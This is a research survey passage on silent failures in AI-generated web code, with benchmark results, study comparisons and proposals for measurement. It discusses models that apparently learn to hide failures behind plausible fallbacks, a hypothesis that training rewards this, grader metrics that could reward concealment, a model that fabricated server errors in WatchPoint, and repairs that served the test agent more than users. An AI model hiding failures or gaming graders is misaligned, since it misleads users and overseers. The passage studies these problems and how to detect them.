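The fallback in the last row is clearly deceptive. Showing invented mugs while reporting the error to the operator is harder to judge, because the operator can fix the fault but a customer may order a mug that doesn't exist in the meantime. Telling the operator is enough when the fault affects only a decorative picture, but customers also need to know when it affects prices, stock or saved data, because they act on that information.

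A console message stays in the customer's browser, where the operator can't see it, unless the page sends it to a monitoring service. During a test the harness reads the console, so a tester can easily notice a logged failure that the operator might miss in production.

Reports to the operator can fail too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working system of AI agents, describes a summary that counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the summary left them out and the audit reported that everything was in order. Elsewhere, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. Someone discovered the fault only when they deliberately broke something that a new check should have caught, and the check still passed.

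The same method works on web pages. A test harness can respond to the product request with a single mug with a distinctive name, then block the request on a second run. If other mugs appear on the second run without any message, the page is showing made-up products in place of the data it failed to load.

### AIRA's comparison of AI and human code

It is harder to establish whether models write code that hides failure more often than people do. The most direct evidence is Parris's comparison of 955 AI-attributed files with 955 matched human-written files. The AI-attributed files came from changes that coding agents had proposed to public projects. The comparison used a scanner called AIRA, which has 15 checks for code that conceals failure. Thirteen run automatically, and two need a human reviewer.

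| Measure | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| The same, JavaScript only | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| The same, TypeScript only | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| The same, Python only | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| Failures in exception handling | 263 | 185 |
| Failures in fallback control | 33 | 35 |
| Degraded results presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

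The AI files had 1.8 times as many high-severity findings, 1.16 times as many medium-severity findings, and almost the same number of low-severity findings (65 and 66). Across all severities, the ratio is 1.3. Fixed rules determine severity, and most checks always assign the same level, so the 1.8 ratio depends heavily on which checks Parris rated as high.

The individual checks support a narrower conclusion, that AI-attributed code swallowed exceptions more often but did no worse on fallback control, which looks for fallbacks scattered through the code. The published results by check don't include a count of success messages returned after a failure, which would be the closest match to the false "Saved for later" message.

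Parris's smaller comparison, of 300 files from each group, was less consistent. AI files had about three times as many high-severity findings as human files in JavaScript, but the groups were roughly even in Python, and the human files did worse in TypeScript. One file accounted for 22 of the 32 findings in the human TypeScript files. Without that file, the AI files did slightly worse. Averages this sensitive to a single file should be treated with caution, although the larger comparison limited the number of files from each project.

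Parris, the sole author, formed the hypothesis first and designed the checks to find what it predicts. The scanner never runs the code, so it can't detect whether a catch block is ever reached or whether another part of the page informs the user. Files matched by language and size still differ in what they do, and there is more reason to catch errors in a file that communicates with servers than in one that calculates dates.

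Parris also had a language model, minimax-m2, review some of the code. In two files, the model marked as passing all 15 checks that the scanner had marked as failing, seven in one file and eight in the other. Parris takes this as a sign that models overlook hidden failures both when they write code and when they review it. But the paper doesn't report a human review of those files, and false alarms from the scanner would produce the same result.

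### What other studies found

Other research on exception handling gives mixed results, partly because the studies use different languages and rules. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* found that overly broad exception handling was the most common problem in commits by AI coding tools, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all the issues it detected. In one case, Claude Code changed the web-archiving program ArchiveBox so that it silently ignored any error while loading a JSON file. The project fixed this within hours.

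All 41,374 cases are in Python, where an except clause can name the kinds of error it catches. A JavaScript catch block catches every kind, so the rule has no direct equivalent. ESLint's core rules can flag an empty catch block but not one that returns sample products. The study shows that the pattern is common in AI commits, but it has no human-written code for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the pattern is less common in code written by people.

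In a direct comparison, however, models caught overly general exceptions in Java less often than people did. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C and asked three models per language to write each one from its description. Catching overly general exceptions was among the five most common problems in the human Java code, with about 10,000 cases. It wasn't in the top five for any of the models, whose fifth most common problems had about 6,000 to 9,000 cases, so no model can have had more than about 9,000 cases.

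The AI functions were also only about half as long. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling altogether. That would cause unhandled errors, not hidden ones. Their main experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, to write single functions without the rest of the project. Parris's files came from agents working on whole projects, so both results could be right.

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that exception-handling problems made up only 0.02% to 0.08% of the code smells (patterns that suggest poor design) in Java code from each of five models. Differences between the models alone can't explain the gap between these figures and the 8.5% in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, which probably reflects what each tool counts.

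Tests often miss error-handling code, so bad fallbacks are more likely to go unnoticed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 sets of changes by five coding agents. Error-handling code, such as try and catch blocks, was the most consistently under-tested kind, and tests missed up to 86.0% of it in Java and 81.0% in Python. This neglect isn't limited to agents. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) studied the test suites of 25 Python systems and found that, for methods that raised any exceptions, a median of one call in ten raised one.

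Running code and making it fail gives stronger evidence than reading it. *Safe by Accident* (2026) tested 9,100 solutions this way, all written by ten models for everyday server tasks such as refunding a customer. Its harness crashed each program just before each write, then ran it again as an operator would. For every model, more than half of the database code that survived the crashes was safe only because of a default setting in the library. The experiment tested crashes on servers, not pages in a browser.

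### Does training favour hidden failures?

Parris explains the excess with the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. Models learn partly from human ratings of their output, and a program that crashes usually gets a worse rating than one that returns a plausible wrong answer. Over many rounds of training, this could teach a model to catch errors and return something believable.

The incentive to hide failures depends on how often the model makes errors and how often the grader misses the hidden ones. Suppose a model makes an error in a share *q* of its attempts, an open failure scores 0, and a hidden one scores 1 with probability *d* and 0 otherwise. Hiding failures then raises the average score by *qd*. The gain disappears if nothing fails during training or if the grader always spots the invented result. It would be largest for a model that makes many mistakes and whose grader checks only that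 the program runs.

*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* makes a similar argument about a different part of training, in which models are rewarded for code that doesn't crash or fail automated tests. It relies on the author's experience and has no measurements. The recommended prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells the model not to add broad try/catch blocks or "success-shaped fallbacks", and to pass errors on or make them visible. The guide doesn't report how often the model added such blocks or fallbacks without the instruction.

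Models may also pick up broad catch blocks from human code, which has plenty of them, or add them because users ask for an app that never crashes. Parris's file comparison can't separate these causes from the effect of rewards.

Parris suggests comparing a model before and after training on human feedback, using the same programming tasks. That would test the part of the hypothesis about human ratings, but automated tests could have the same effect later in training. A more complete experiment would train copies of one model with graders that differ only in how they score hidden failures. It would then open each copy's pages in a browser with their data requests blocked and compare the share that tell the user something went wrong.

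## How often runtime errors occur in model-generated front-end code

The most direct figures come from *EvoWeb*, a benchmark published in October 2026, where runtime errors affected between 0.5% and 36.6% of requests, depending on the model. These figures combine visible and silent faults, which no published study seems to separate. Rates for particular kinds of silent failure have to be pieced together from studies that counted different things.

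### Errors in apps that keep changing

EvoWeb gives a coding agent ten requests for each of 32 apps, including shops, forums and dashboards. The first request is for the app, and the other nine are for additions, such as a button that pins a link to the top of its group. The agent keeps working on the same code, with up to 20 turns per request, and never sees the test results. After each request, a second agent opens the app in a browser and runs five short tests.

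The researchers also recorded two kinds of error after each request. A build error meant that the production build failed. A runtime error meant that, during the browser tests, the app threw an uncaught exception, triggered a React error boundary or failed to load one of its own code modules.

| Model | Build errors, % of requests | Runtime errors, % of requests | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.694 |
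| Kimi K3 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.684 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.622 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.608 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.607 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.552 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.529 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.2 | 6.1 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T-A95B | 3.1 | 15.4 | 0.503 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.488 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 0.9 | 13.4 | 0.315 |
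| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 2.5 | 36.6 | 0.162 |

In EvoWeb, every model had more runtime errors than build errors, and the median runtime error rate was about 4.7%. The difference is probably partly because an agent can run the build itself and read the message if it fails, while a runtime error may appear only when someone opens the page and uses it. EvoWeb also counted the agents' failed tool calls, such as an attempt to replace text that wasn't in the file. These had almost no correlation with app quality, because the agent saw each failure and corrected it in the next step.

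Runtime errors became more common as the requests accumulated. Each new feature can break an old one. Across all the models, 5.2% of tests that had once passed no longer passed fully when repeated.

EvoWeb counts an error after every request at which it is still present, so an error that appears with the third request and stays until the end counts eight times. For Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 36.6% means 117 affected requests, which could come from as few as 12 apps or from all 32. The figure does not measure how likely a newly generated app is to have an error. That chance is probably lower for an app built from a single prompt, since errors became more common after later requests.

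The Grade in the last column runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the app passed its tests over all ten requests. Models with fewer runtime errors tended to have higher Grades. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the two measures rank the models, was −0.72, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Build errors had a weaker correlation with Grade, at −0.52.

GPT 5.6 Terra is the main exception. It had the second-lowest runtime error rate but only the tenth-highest Grade, so its apps often failed their tests without throwing an error. Leaving it out would change the correlation to about −0.87.

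Part of the correlation comes from the way the Grade works. If *a*ᵣ is the average test score after request *r*, and *m*ᵣ₋₁ is the lowest score after any earlier request (1 if there is none), then for ten requests

Grade = (a₁m₀ + a₂m₁ + … + a₁₀m₉) / 10

The formula represents users who give up on an app after a bad enough result. If the first request scores 0.5 and the other nine score 1, the Grade is 0.50. If only the last request scores 0.5, the Grade is 0.95. An early crash can therefore lower the Grade for the whole sequence, even if the agent repairs it straight away.

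### Which faults the error rate includes

EvoWeb's definition of a runtime error includes both faults that are usually silent, such as an exception in a click handler, and visible ones, such as a rendering error or missing module that leaves a blank page. The benchmark reports one total for all of these, so its runtime error rate doesn't show how often silent failures occur.

The definition also leaves out many silent failures, such as errors that the app's code catches and hides, photographs or fonts that fail to load from another site, and buttons with no handler.

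Some failures were unlikely to occur in the benchmark because its requests had to be possible in a React app that runs entirely in the browser with built-in sample data. The requests couldn't require outside services, live data, logins or file uploads. Such an app makes few data requests that could fail and has no server-rendered HTML that could differ from what the browser renders. An online shop with a real server could have more silent failures than the benchmark apps did.

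The tests also avoided dragging, hovering, using sliders and navigating by keyboard, because the browser agent couldn't do these reliably. The harness would therefore probably never trigger an exception in a slider's handler.

### How many tests the errors cost

For four models, EvoWeb also reports why tests failed, using another model, Sonnet 5, to sort the tests that scored zero by cause. Fable 5 failed 8.4% of its tests. Runtime or build errors caused 2.2% of those failures, or about 0.2% of all its tests.

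| Share of all tests | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed for any reason | 8.4% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| Runtime or build error | 0.2% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Control does not respond | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Action accepted, but data or other views do not update | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Fable 5 failed more than eight times as many tests because of unresponsive controls and missing updates as because of runtime and build errors. A harness that counted only errors would miss most of these faults. For Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, the two kinds of failure were about equally common.

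The table also suggests that many of the recorded errors were easy to see. At most 3.1% of Opus 4.8's requests had a runtime or build error, yet such errors caused 2.3% of its tests to fail. If those tests belonged to the affected requests, the error caused about three-quarters of the tests on an affected app to fail. One dead button would rarely cause that many failures, so many of the errors probably broke a whole page or the whole app. For Haiku 4.5, the same calculation gives about half of the tests.

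These shares are approximate. In a check of 300 tests, the browser agent gave 57 a score of zero. People agreed with 48 of those scores and judged four of the other nine tests to be full passes. A figure as small as 0.2% is also based on very few failed tests.

### Console errors per thousand lines

In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured console errors on a larger set of pages. They collected 1,572 real user requests to an online AI service, then gave all of them to 12 models and 165 of them to two agents. The models had to write plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, without a framework such as React.

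The harness opens each page in a browser, counts the console messages marked as errors and calculates a score:

score = max(0, 100 − 20 × errors per 1,000 lines of code)

The same single error can produce very different scores.

| Length of the page's code | Errors per 1,000 lines | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lines | 10 | 0 |
| 200 lines | 5 | 0 |
| 500 lines | 2 | 60 |
| 2,000 lines | 0.5 | 90 |

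Dividing the number of errors by the length of the code makes sense for estimating how often a programmer makes mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many pages are broken. An error that stops the main menu from working is as bad for the user of a 2,000-line page as for the user of a 100-line page. A model can also improve its score by writing more lines.

The harness loads the pages but doesn't interact with them, so an error in a click handler doesn't lower the score. Pages that time out or never finish loading can be left out of the average instead of scoring zero.

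Liu and colleagues report the results as z-scores, which give each model's distance from the average in standard deviations. A higher z-score is better. This table compares some of the models and agents on console errors and on a separate measure of error handling:

| Model or agent | Console errors | Error handling |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5-Codex-High | 0.14 | −0.15 |
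| GPT-5-High | 0.10 | −0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax Agent | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| Manus | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.40 | 0.39 |

GLM-4.5 had the best console score and GPT-4o the worst, but only 0.6 standard deviations separated them. Pages by the same model probably differed by much more than that. These z-scores can't be converted into a share of pages with errors. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

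GPT-4o had the best error-handling score and the worst console score. GPT-5-High had the worst error-handling score, yet it ranked first in the benchmark overall. The way the error-handling measure works may explain some of this. It searches the code for functions that seem to need error handling, such as those that load or store data. It then checks whether each one contains a try/catch block or something similar. If *r* functions need error handling and *u* of them lack it, the score is

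100 × (1 − log₂(1 + u / (r + 1)))

The check doesn't measure what the code does after catching an error. If the shop's loadProducts function is the only one on the page that needs error handling, a version with no catch block has *r* = 1 and *u* = 1 and scores about 42. A version that catches the error and returns six invented mugs scores 100. A version that throws the error and lets the calling code show a message would probably score only 42, because the catch block is outside the function.

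The console measure could make this worse. If the server returns its home page with status 200 for the product request, the version with invented mugs logs nothing. The version that shows the customer an error also logs it to the console, which lowers its score. A model trained on these two scores could learn to hide failures.

GPT-4o's pages may also have been simpler. The error-handling measure gave no score for 442 of the model's 1,572 pages, most likely because many of them contained no function of the kind it evaluates. If the pages were also shorter than those of other models, each console error would have lowered GPT-4o's score more than theirs.

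### Shares of failures by type

*FullStack-Agent* (2026) comes closest to a breakdown by type of failure. It classifies the front-end failures found in a manual inspection of 300 failed cases, 50 from each of six coding agents.

| Type of front-end failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The feature does not exist | 29.7% |
| A component does not respond | 23.7% |
| The website does not start | 14.3% |
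| The page cannot fetch data from the server | 9.7% |
| Submitting a form returns an error | 9.7% |
| The code refers to a missing file | 4.7% |
| The colours are wrong | 3.0% |
| The code refers to a missing module | 2.7% |
| The code has a syntax error | 2.7% |

Unresponsive components, failed data requests and missing files together make up 38.1% of the failures. Not all of these are silent, since a page that can't fetch its data may show an error message, and a missing picture may leave a broken-image icon. Hydration mismatches have no separate category. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how likely an app is to have each fault. Because 50 cases were taken from every agent, an agent that rarely fails has the same weight as one that often does.

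The share of apps that fail to start has fallen as models have improved. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), 14.0% of the apps from the five weakest models didn't start, while every app from the top models did. The top five models still scored zero on 12.8% of their apps. Among failed workflows in apps that did start, 46.7% failed because a feature was missing and 20.4% because of account problems, such as a broken login. Only 6.0% failed because the page didn't display something or the tester couldn't reach a page. Many of these faults would be hard to spot in one screenshot. However, the categories describe what the tester experienced, so they don't show how often an exception caused the failure.

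Niu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Dashboard2Code*, asked models to copy 180 interactive dashboards in Dash, a Python framework for web apps. They compared how often the generated code ran to how often a tester could carry out tasks in the resulting dashboard. The results below are from the runs where models could read the page's structure as well as see screenshots.

| Model | Dashboards that ran | Tasks the tester could carry out |
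|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 63.3% | 12.8% |

The gap between how often code ran and how often it was usable was small for the strongest model and very large for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. A task also failed if the dashboard lacked a control the task needed, so the gap includes visible omissions. These models are older than most in EvoWeb, but the pattern is similar. Weak models are much better at producing code that runs than code that works.

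*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on 70 problems. The models averaged 95.3% for interaction responsiveness and 70.5% for visual quality, but only 51.5% of the apps met all the essential requirements for their main purpose. Small failure rates add up within an app, which is also how Guo and colleagues could find an unresponsive control in 90.1% of the apps they audited. Apps in *JoyFrontBench* had to pass build and runtime checks, but the main results combine these with the other requirements, so they don't include a separate runtime error rate.

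### Errors on human-written websites

Websites written by people have runtime errors too. *Fully Automated HTML and Javascript Rewriting for Constructing a Self-healing Web Proxy* (Hamadi, Durieux and Monperrus, 2018) reports JavaScript errors on 4,282 of 96,174 randomly chosen pages, or 4.5%, visited over eight days. To choose each page, a crawler searched Google for two random English words and opened the first result. It then waited seven seconds, scrolled to the bottom and waited another second.

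This is close to EvoWeb's median of 4.7%, but probably by coincidence. The crawler never clicked anything, while EvoWeb's agent operated the apps. However, the public pages depended on many more outside files. The 555 pages whose errors the researchers could reproduce used an average of 36 scripts each, including code for advertising and visitor tracking. EvoWeb's apps had no outside services that could fail. The units also differ, since the crawler counted pages and EvoWeb counted requests to change an app.

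The choice of sites also has a large effect. Hamadi and colleagues cite a study from about 2010 that found errors on most of the web's most visited sites. Neither figure is a good guide to human-written websites today. A fair comparison would require people and models to build the same apps.

The crawl shows how hard it is to judge how serious an error is from the console alone. On one page, the last line of a script used a variable that doesn't exist in browsers. This threw an exception, but there was no code left to run, and fixing the error changed nothing for the visitor. On another page, an exception prevented two buttons from appearing, one of which let visitors opt out of tracking. The rest of the page looked normal, so visitors had no reason to think anything was missing.

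The researchers could reproduce the errors on only 13% of the affected pages. The other errors had depended on timing, or the site's developers had already fixed them. Researchers studying generated apps can save the code so that later fixes don't affect it, but they still need to run each app more than once to catch errors that depend on timing.

### How to measure silent failures

A better study would start with newly generated apps and count the share with at least one silent failure of each kind, using a separate test and denominator for each. The prompts would need to ask for a mix of apps, including some with a real server and some with server-rendered pages.

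| Kind of failure | What the harness does | What counts as a failure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhandled data request | Uses the app normally, then blocks each request or returns a 500 | The error goes unhandled and the page looks normal | Apps that request data |
| Click handler or inert control | Operates every control | The expected result is missing and the page shows no error | Apps with controls |
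| Hydration mismatch | Gives the browser a different time zone and language from the server | The framework reports a mismatch and the page looks normal | Apps with server-rendered pages |
| Fallback | Blocks each image, font and data request | A substitute appears and the user gets no warning | Apps that load files or data |

An app that makes no data requests can't mishandle one, so including it in the denominator would understate how often the model's code mishandles them.

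Failures during normal use should be counted separately from failures that the harness causes. The first count measures how often the app is already broken, and the second measures how badly it handles faults elsewhere. Kara and colleagues' proxy could cause the second kind, because it can imitate timeouts, overload and other server problems.

To establish that a failure is silent, the study also needs judges who see only screenshots of each page before and after an action, not the logs, and mark anything that seems broken. If the harness finds a fault and the judges don't, the fault is silent. The judges should also see pages with no known faults, because a judge who marks every page as broken would otherwise appear to notice every fault.

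Browser logs won't show the cause of every missing result. Luo and colleagues have a coding agent add logging statements to a copy of the app. These statements can record whether a click reached its handler and what changed afterwards. The researchers warn that the added code can occasionally change the app's behaviour, so the study should measure failure rates on the original app and use the copy only to find causes.

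**How many apps.** Suppose the true rate of one kind of failure is about 3%, and the researchers want a 95% confidence interval that extends one percentage point either way. The usual formula for a proportion *p* and a margin *d* gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,118

The study would therefore need about 1,100 independent apps per model. If only a third of the apps requested data, it would need about 3,400 per model to measure failed data requests this precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 3% rate in one model and a 4% rate in another, it would need about 5,300 apps from each, although giving both models the same prompts could reduce that number.

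Successive requests within one app can't replace independent apps, because an error often survives from one request to the next. If *m* results come from the same app and have a correlation of ρ, the sample must be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

EvoWeb has ten requests per app. If the correlation between results for the same app were 0.5, its 320 requests would provide about as much information as 58 independent ones. The margin of error around a 3% rate from one run would then be about 4.4 percentage points, rather than 1.9 if all 320 were independent. By this estimate, the differences between most of the models in the middle of EvoWeb's table could be due to chance.

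Generating each app several times shows whether a fault is typical of the model or happened once. In JoyFrontBench, each model attempted every problem three times and, on average, had both successes and failures on 48.6% of the problems. If the attempts had been independent, about 74% of the problems would have had mixed results, which implies a correlation of about 0.34 between attempts at the same problem. If runtime errors behaved similarly, using three attempts per prompt would raise the number of apps required from 1,118 to about 1,900, generated from about 630 prompts. Adding a new prompt therefore improves an estimate of the average rate more than repeating an existing one.

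Comparisons of error rates should also keep the coding tool fixed. Qiao and colleagues ran the same five models in two agent programs, OpenHands and OpenCode, and one model's success rate differed by 11.9 percentage points between them. A reported error rate therefore reflects both the model and its tools.

**How many faults the harness misses.** The researchers could plant known faults in working apps, as Lei and colleagues do in WebCompass, and count how many the harness finds. They would also need to know how often it reports a fault in an app that has none. If the harness reports faults in a share *a* of apps, detects a share *s* of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones, the corrected rate is

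(a − f) / (s − f)

For example, a harness might report faults in 4% of apps, detect 80% of faulty apps and wrongly flag 1% of sound ones. The corrected rate is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 3.8%. False alarms matter more as models improve. If the harness reports faults in only 1.5% of a better model's apps, the same correction gives about 0.6%, and more than half of the reports are false. Researchers would have to check every reported fault by hand.

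## What logs add when generated apps are judged or repaired

With the logs, a judge can detect a failure on a page that looks normal, and a model repairing the app can find the line that failed. But working pages also log errors and warnings, so both uses start with deciding which entries matter.

### Harmless and harmful entries

A test of the mug shop might produce these five entries:

| Entry | Preceding action | Effect on the customer | Decision |
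|---|---|---|---|
| 404 for the browser tab icon | Page load | None | Ignore |
| Warning that a browser function is deprecated (due for removal) | Page load | None yet | Keep for maintenance |
| Blocked request to an analytics company | Every click | None | Ignore if the tasks still work |
| 500 for /api/products | Page load | Prices may be out of date | Repair |
| Uncaught exception in the cart code | Click on "Add to cart" | The cart stays empty | Repair |

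An error from the app's own code or server usually matters more than one from an advertising company, a browser extension or the development server. The harness has to record full URLs to sort entries by origin, because a path such as /collect doesn't show whose server it is on. Origin alone can mislead, though, because a failure to load a payment form from another company matters far more than a failure to load the tab icon from a shop's own server.

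Comparing logs across runs shows which action triggers an entry. If an exception appears in every run that includes a click on "Add to cart" and in no run without one, the click almost certainly triggers it. An entry that appears in both kinds of run probably comes from start-up code, a timer or a background request.

The effect on the user's task is the best guide to whether a logged error matters, and the harness can test that effect by removing the suspected cause. If a missing icon causes a 404, the harness can supply a valid icon. If every task then ends as before, the 404 was harmless. An exception in the app's own code deserves more caution even when nothing seems wrong, because it may have broken a task that nobody tested.

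A harmless-looking entry can also explain a harmful one:

```js
function addToCart(mug) {
  analytics.track('add_to_cart', mug.id);
  setItems([...items, mug]);
}
```

If a privacy tool blocks the analytics company's script, the variable `analytics` doesn't exist, so the handler throws on its first line and never adds the mug to the cart. A log filter that drops every failed request to another site would keep the exception but remove the clue to its cause.

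Luo and colleagues use a language model for this sorting. They prompt it to discard exact duplicates, anything unrelated to the tested task, and messages from frameworks, browser extensions and third-party libraries. It keeps user actions, requests, exceptions and state changes, as well as gaps, such as data that loaded but never appeared on the page.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate log check raises mostly false alarms when few apps are faulty. If a share *p* of apps are faulty, and the check flags a share *s* of the faulty ones and a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of its alarms that are right is

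ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the check catches 80% of faulty apps and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 apps at two fault rates. The higher rate, 36.6%, is the worst runtime error rate in EvoWeb, used here as if it were a share of apps.

| | 3% of apps faulty | 36.6% of apps faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty apps | 30 | 366 |
| Faulty apps flagged | 24 | 293 |
| Sound apps flagged | 97 | 63 |
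| Share of alarms that are right | 20% | 82% |
| Share of unflagged apps that are faulty | 0.7% | 11% |

If 3% of a strong model's apps are faulty, catching every one would raise the share of correct alarms to only 24%. Flagging 2.5% of sound apps instead of 10% would raise it to about 50%. Better triage therefore makes alarms on these apps more accurate by far more than a more sensitive check does, and an alarm is a reason to test the app further before lowering its score. For a weak model's apps, most alarms are correct, but a log that triggers no alarm is poor evidence that the app works.

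### Repair with a record of what happened

The strongest evidence that runtime records help comes from repair. Luo and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 101 web apps, and a browser agent attempted 647 tasks in them, such as submitting a form. A coding agent then added logging statements to a copy of each app, and the browser agent repeated the tasks there. A repair model had one chance to fix the original code. It always received the source code, the tasks, the expected results and the outcome of each task.

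| Extra information for the repair model | Tasks passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 399 | 61.7% |
| None | 438 | 67.7% |
| Raw telemetry (the records from the inserted statements) | 484 | 74.8% |
| A summary of the telemetry | 493 | 76.2% |

With telemetry summaries, repair passed 106 tasks that it failed without telemetry, and failed 51 that it passed without telemetry. The net gain of 55 tasks is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00001). Repairs vary from run to run, so the 51 losses don't necessarily mean that telemetry misled the model. Results also differed on 121 tasks between repair with summaries and repair with raw logs, although both used the same underlying records. Of those tasks, 65 passed only with summaries and 56 only with raw logs, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.47).

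Summarising the telemetry also saved little money. It reduced the telemetry from an average of 52.9 kilobytes per project to 477 bytes, but total token use fell by only 1.6%. Repair cost about $0.41 per project with summaries, $0.42 with raw telemetry and $0.28 with neither.

The gain was smaller for the other three models tested. Telemetry summaries added 5.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 5.7 for Qwen3.5-Plus and 2.9 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On a second benchmark, where the model already receives error messages from failed tests before its second attempt, telemetry raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 21.7% to 29.8%.

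The inserted statements record much more than an ordinary console log, so these figures don't measure the value of ordinary logs. If a button's handler changes the wrong variable, the console would be empty, but the telemetry could show the click, the change and the missing update. Broken navigation accounted for 33 of the 106 gains and form workflows for 30, and such faults often throw no exception. The experiment didn't test a repair model given only the ordinary console and network logs.

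Some of the repairs may have helped the testing agent more than a human user. In an app for logging customer calls, the agent had to choose a client from a standard dropdown. The telemetry showed that the client data had loaded but no client was then selected. The repair model replaced the dropdown with clickable cards, and the agent completed the task. The agent's instructions let it click, type, scroll, wait, go back and answer, but gave it no separate action for choosing from a list. A person might have used the original dropdown without trouble.

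The researchers inspected 30 of the 106 gains. They judged 24 to be real functional repairs and two to be partly functional. The other four only made a working result easier for the agent to operate or see. If the sample is typical, about 14 of the 106 gains were like these four. The researchers didn't report a similar inspection of the 51 losses.

False records can make repairs less likely to succeed. *WatchPoint* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a script to inspect the running app, and the coding model receives the script's raw output. This avoids a second model's interpretation, but the model writing the script can make it print anything. On a calculator project, GLM-5 made up a page title and server errors. The success rate fell from 11 of 20 tasks to 4 of 20. A repair system should therefore get its errors from the browser's own events where it can.

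### What using the app adds without logs

A judge who uses the app can learn some of what a log would reveal. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with records of screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, but no console or network logs.

| Task | Code only | Code and a screenshot | Code and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which of two websites a person preferred | 65.6% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
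| Decide whether a requirement works | 77.0% | Not tested | 81.6% |
| Repair broken requirements within five attempts | 55.4% | Not tested | 75.5% |

The preference figures come from 6,858 pairs of websites, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. When GPT 5.6 Luna was the judge, interaction made no significant difference. The requirements come from browser games whose users had complained about particular faults, such as the player falling through platforms. The 77.0% and 81.6% match the unweighted averages of accuracy on broken and working requirements. Most of the gain was on the broken ones, where accuracy rose from 63.0% to 71.1%.

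Repair improved the most. GPT 5.6 Luna repaired the games and checked its own work, either from the code alone or by playing. The stronger GPT 5.6 Sol then judged which repairs had succeeded. Sol played the games to reach the verdicts in the table, which might have favoured repairs Luna had made by playing. However, Chi and colleagues found that those repairs still had an advantage when Sol judged from the code alone.

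*VideoVIBE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for diagnosing faults in generated websites. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64.5 with the code and a video of someone using the site, 54.8 with the code alone and 64.2 with the video alone. Given these results, logs are worth adding only if they improve a judge that already uses the app, as well as one that sees a single screenshot.

Published tests of judges tend not to compare judgments made with and without logs. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) assembled 240 generated interfaces with their code, screenshots, browser actions and runtime logs. The researchers reran the judge without the code, without the screenshot, without the record of actions, and without the private scoring guide, but they never removed only the logs.

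WebCompass judges newly generated sites with an agent that collects console logs, screenshots and the state of the DOM, and it discards any score without such evidence. Lei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between their best judge's scores and human scores on this task. That supports the procedure as a whole, but they didn't test the judge without console logs, so we don't know how much the logs contribute.

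### A grader that looks for the result

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *WebGrader*, built a grader that includes console and network events in its evidence but bases its verdict on whether the requested result appears. From the user's request alone, a model lists what the app must let people do. It then writes a browser test for each item, with the starting conditions, the main action and the expected result. The harness runs the test and records screenshots, the DOM, server responses, stored data and log events. A model gives one of three verdicts:

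- Pass means that the main action ran and the evidence shows the expected result.
- Fail means that the result was wrong, a control was missing, or the app didn't build or let the test reach the action.
- Inconclusive means that the grader or its equipment was at fault, for example because the browser crashed.

To test WebGrader, the researchers copied working apps and introduced one fault into the source code of each copy. WebGrader caught 136 of the 160 faulty copies (85%) and accepted 19 of 20 working apps. A grader that followed fixed rules caught 20% of the faults, and one that used a model to operate the page caught 60%.

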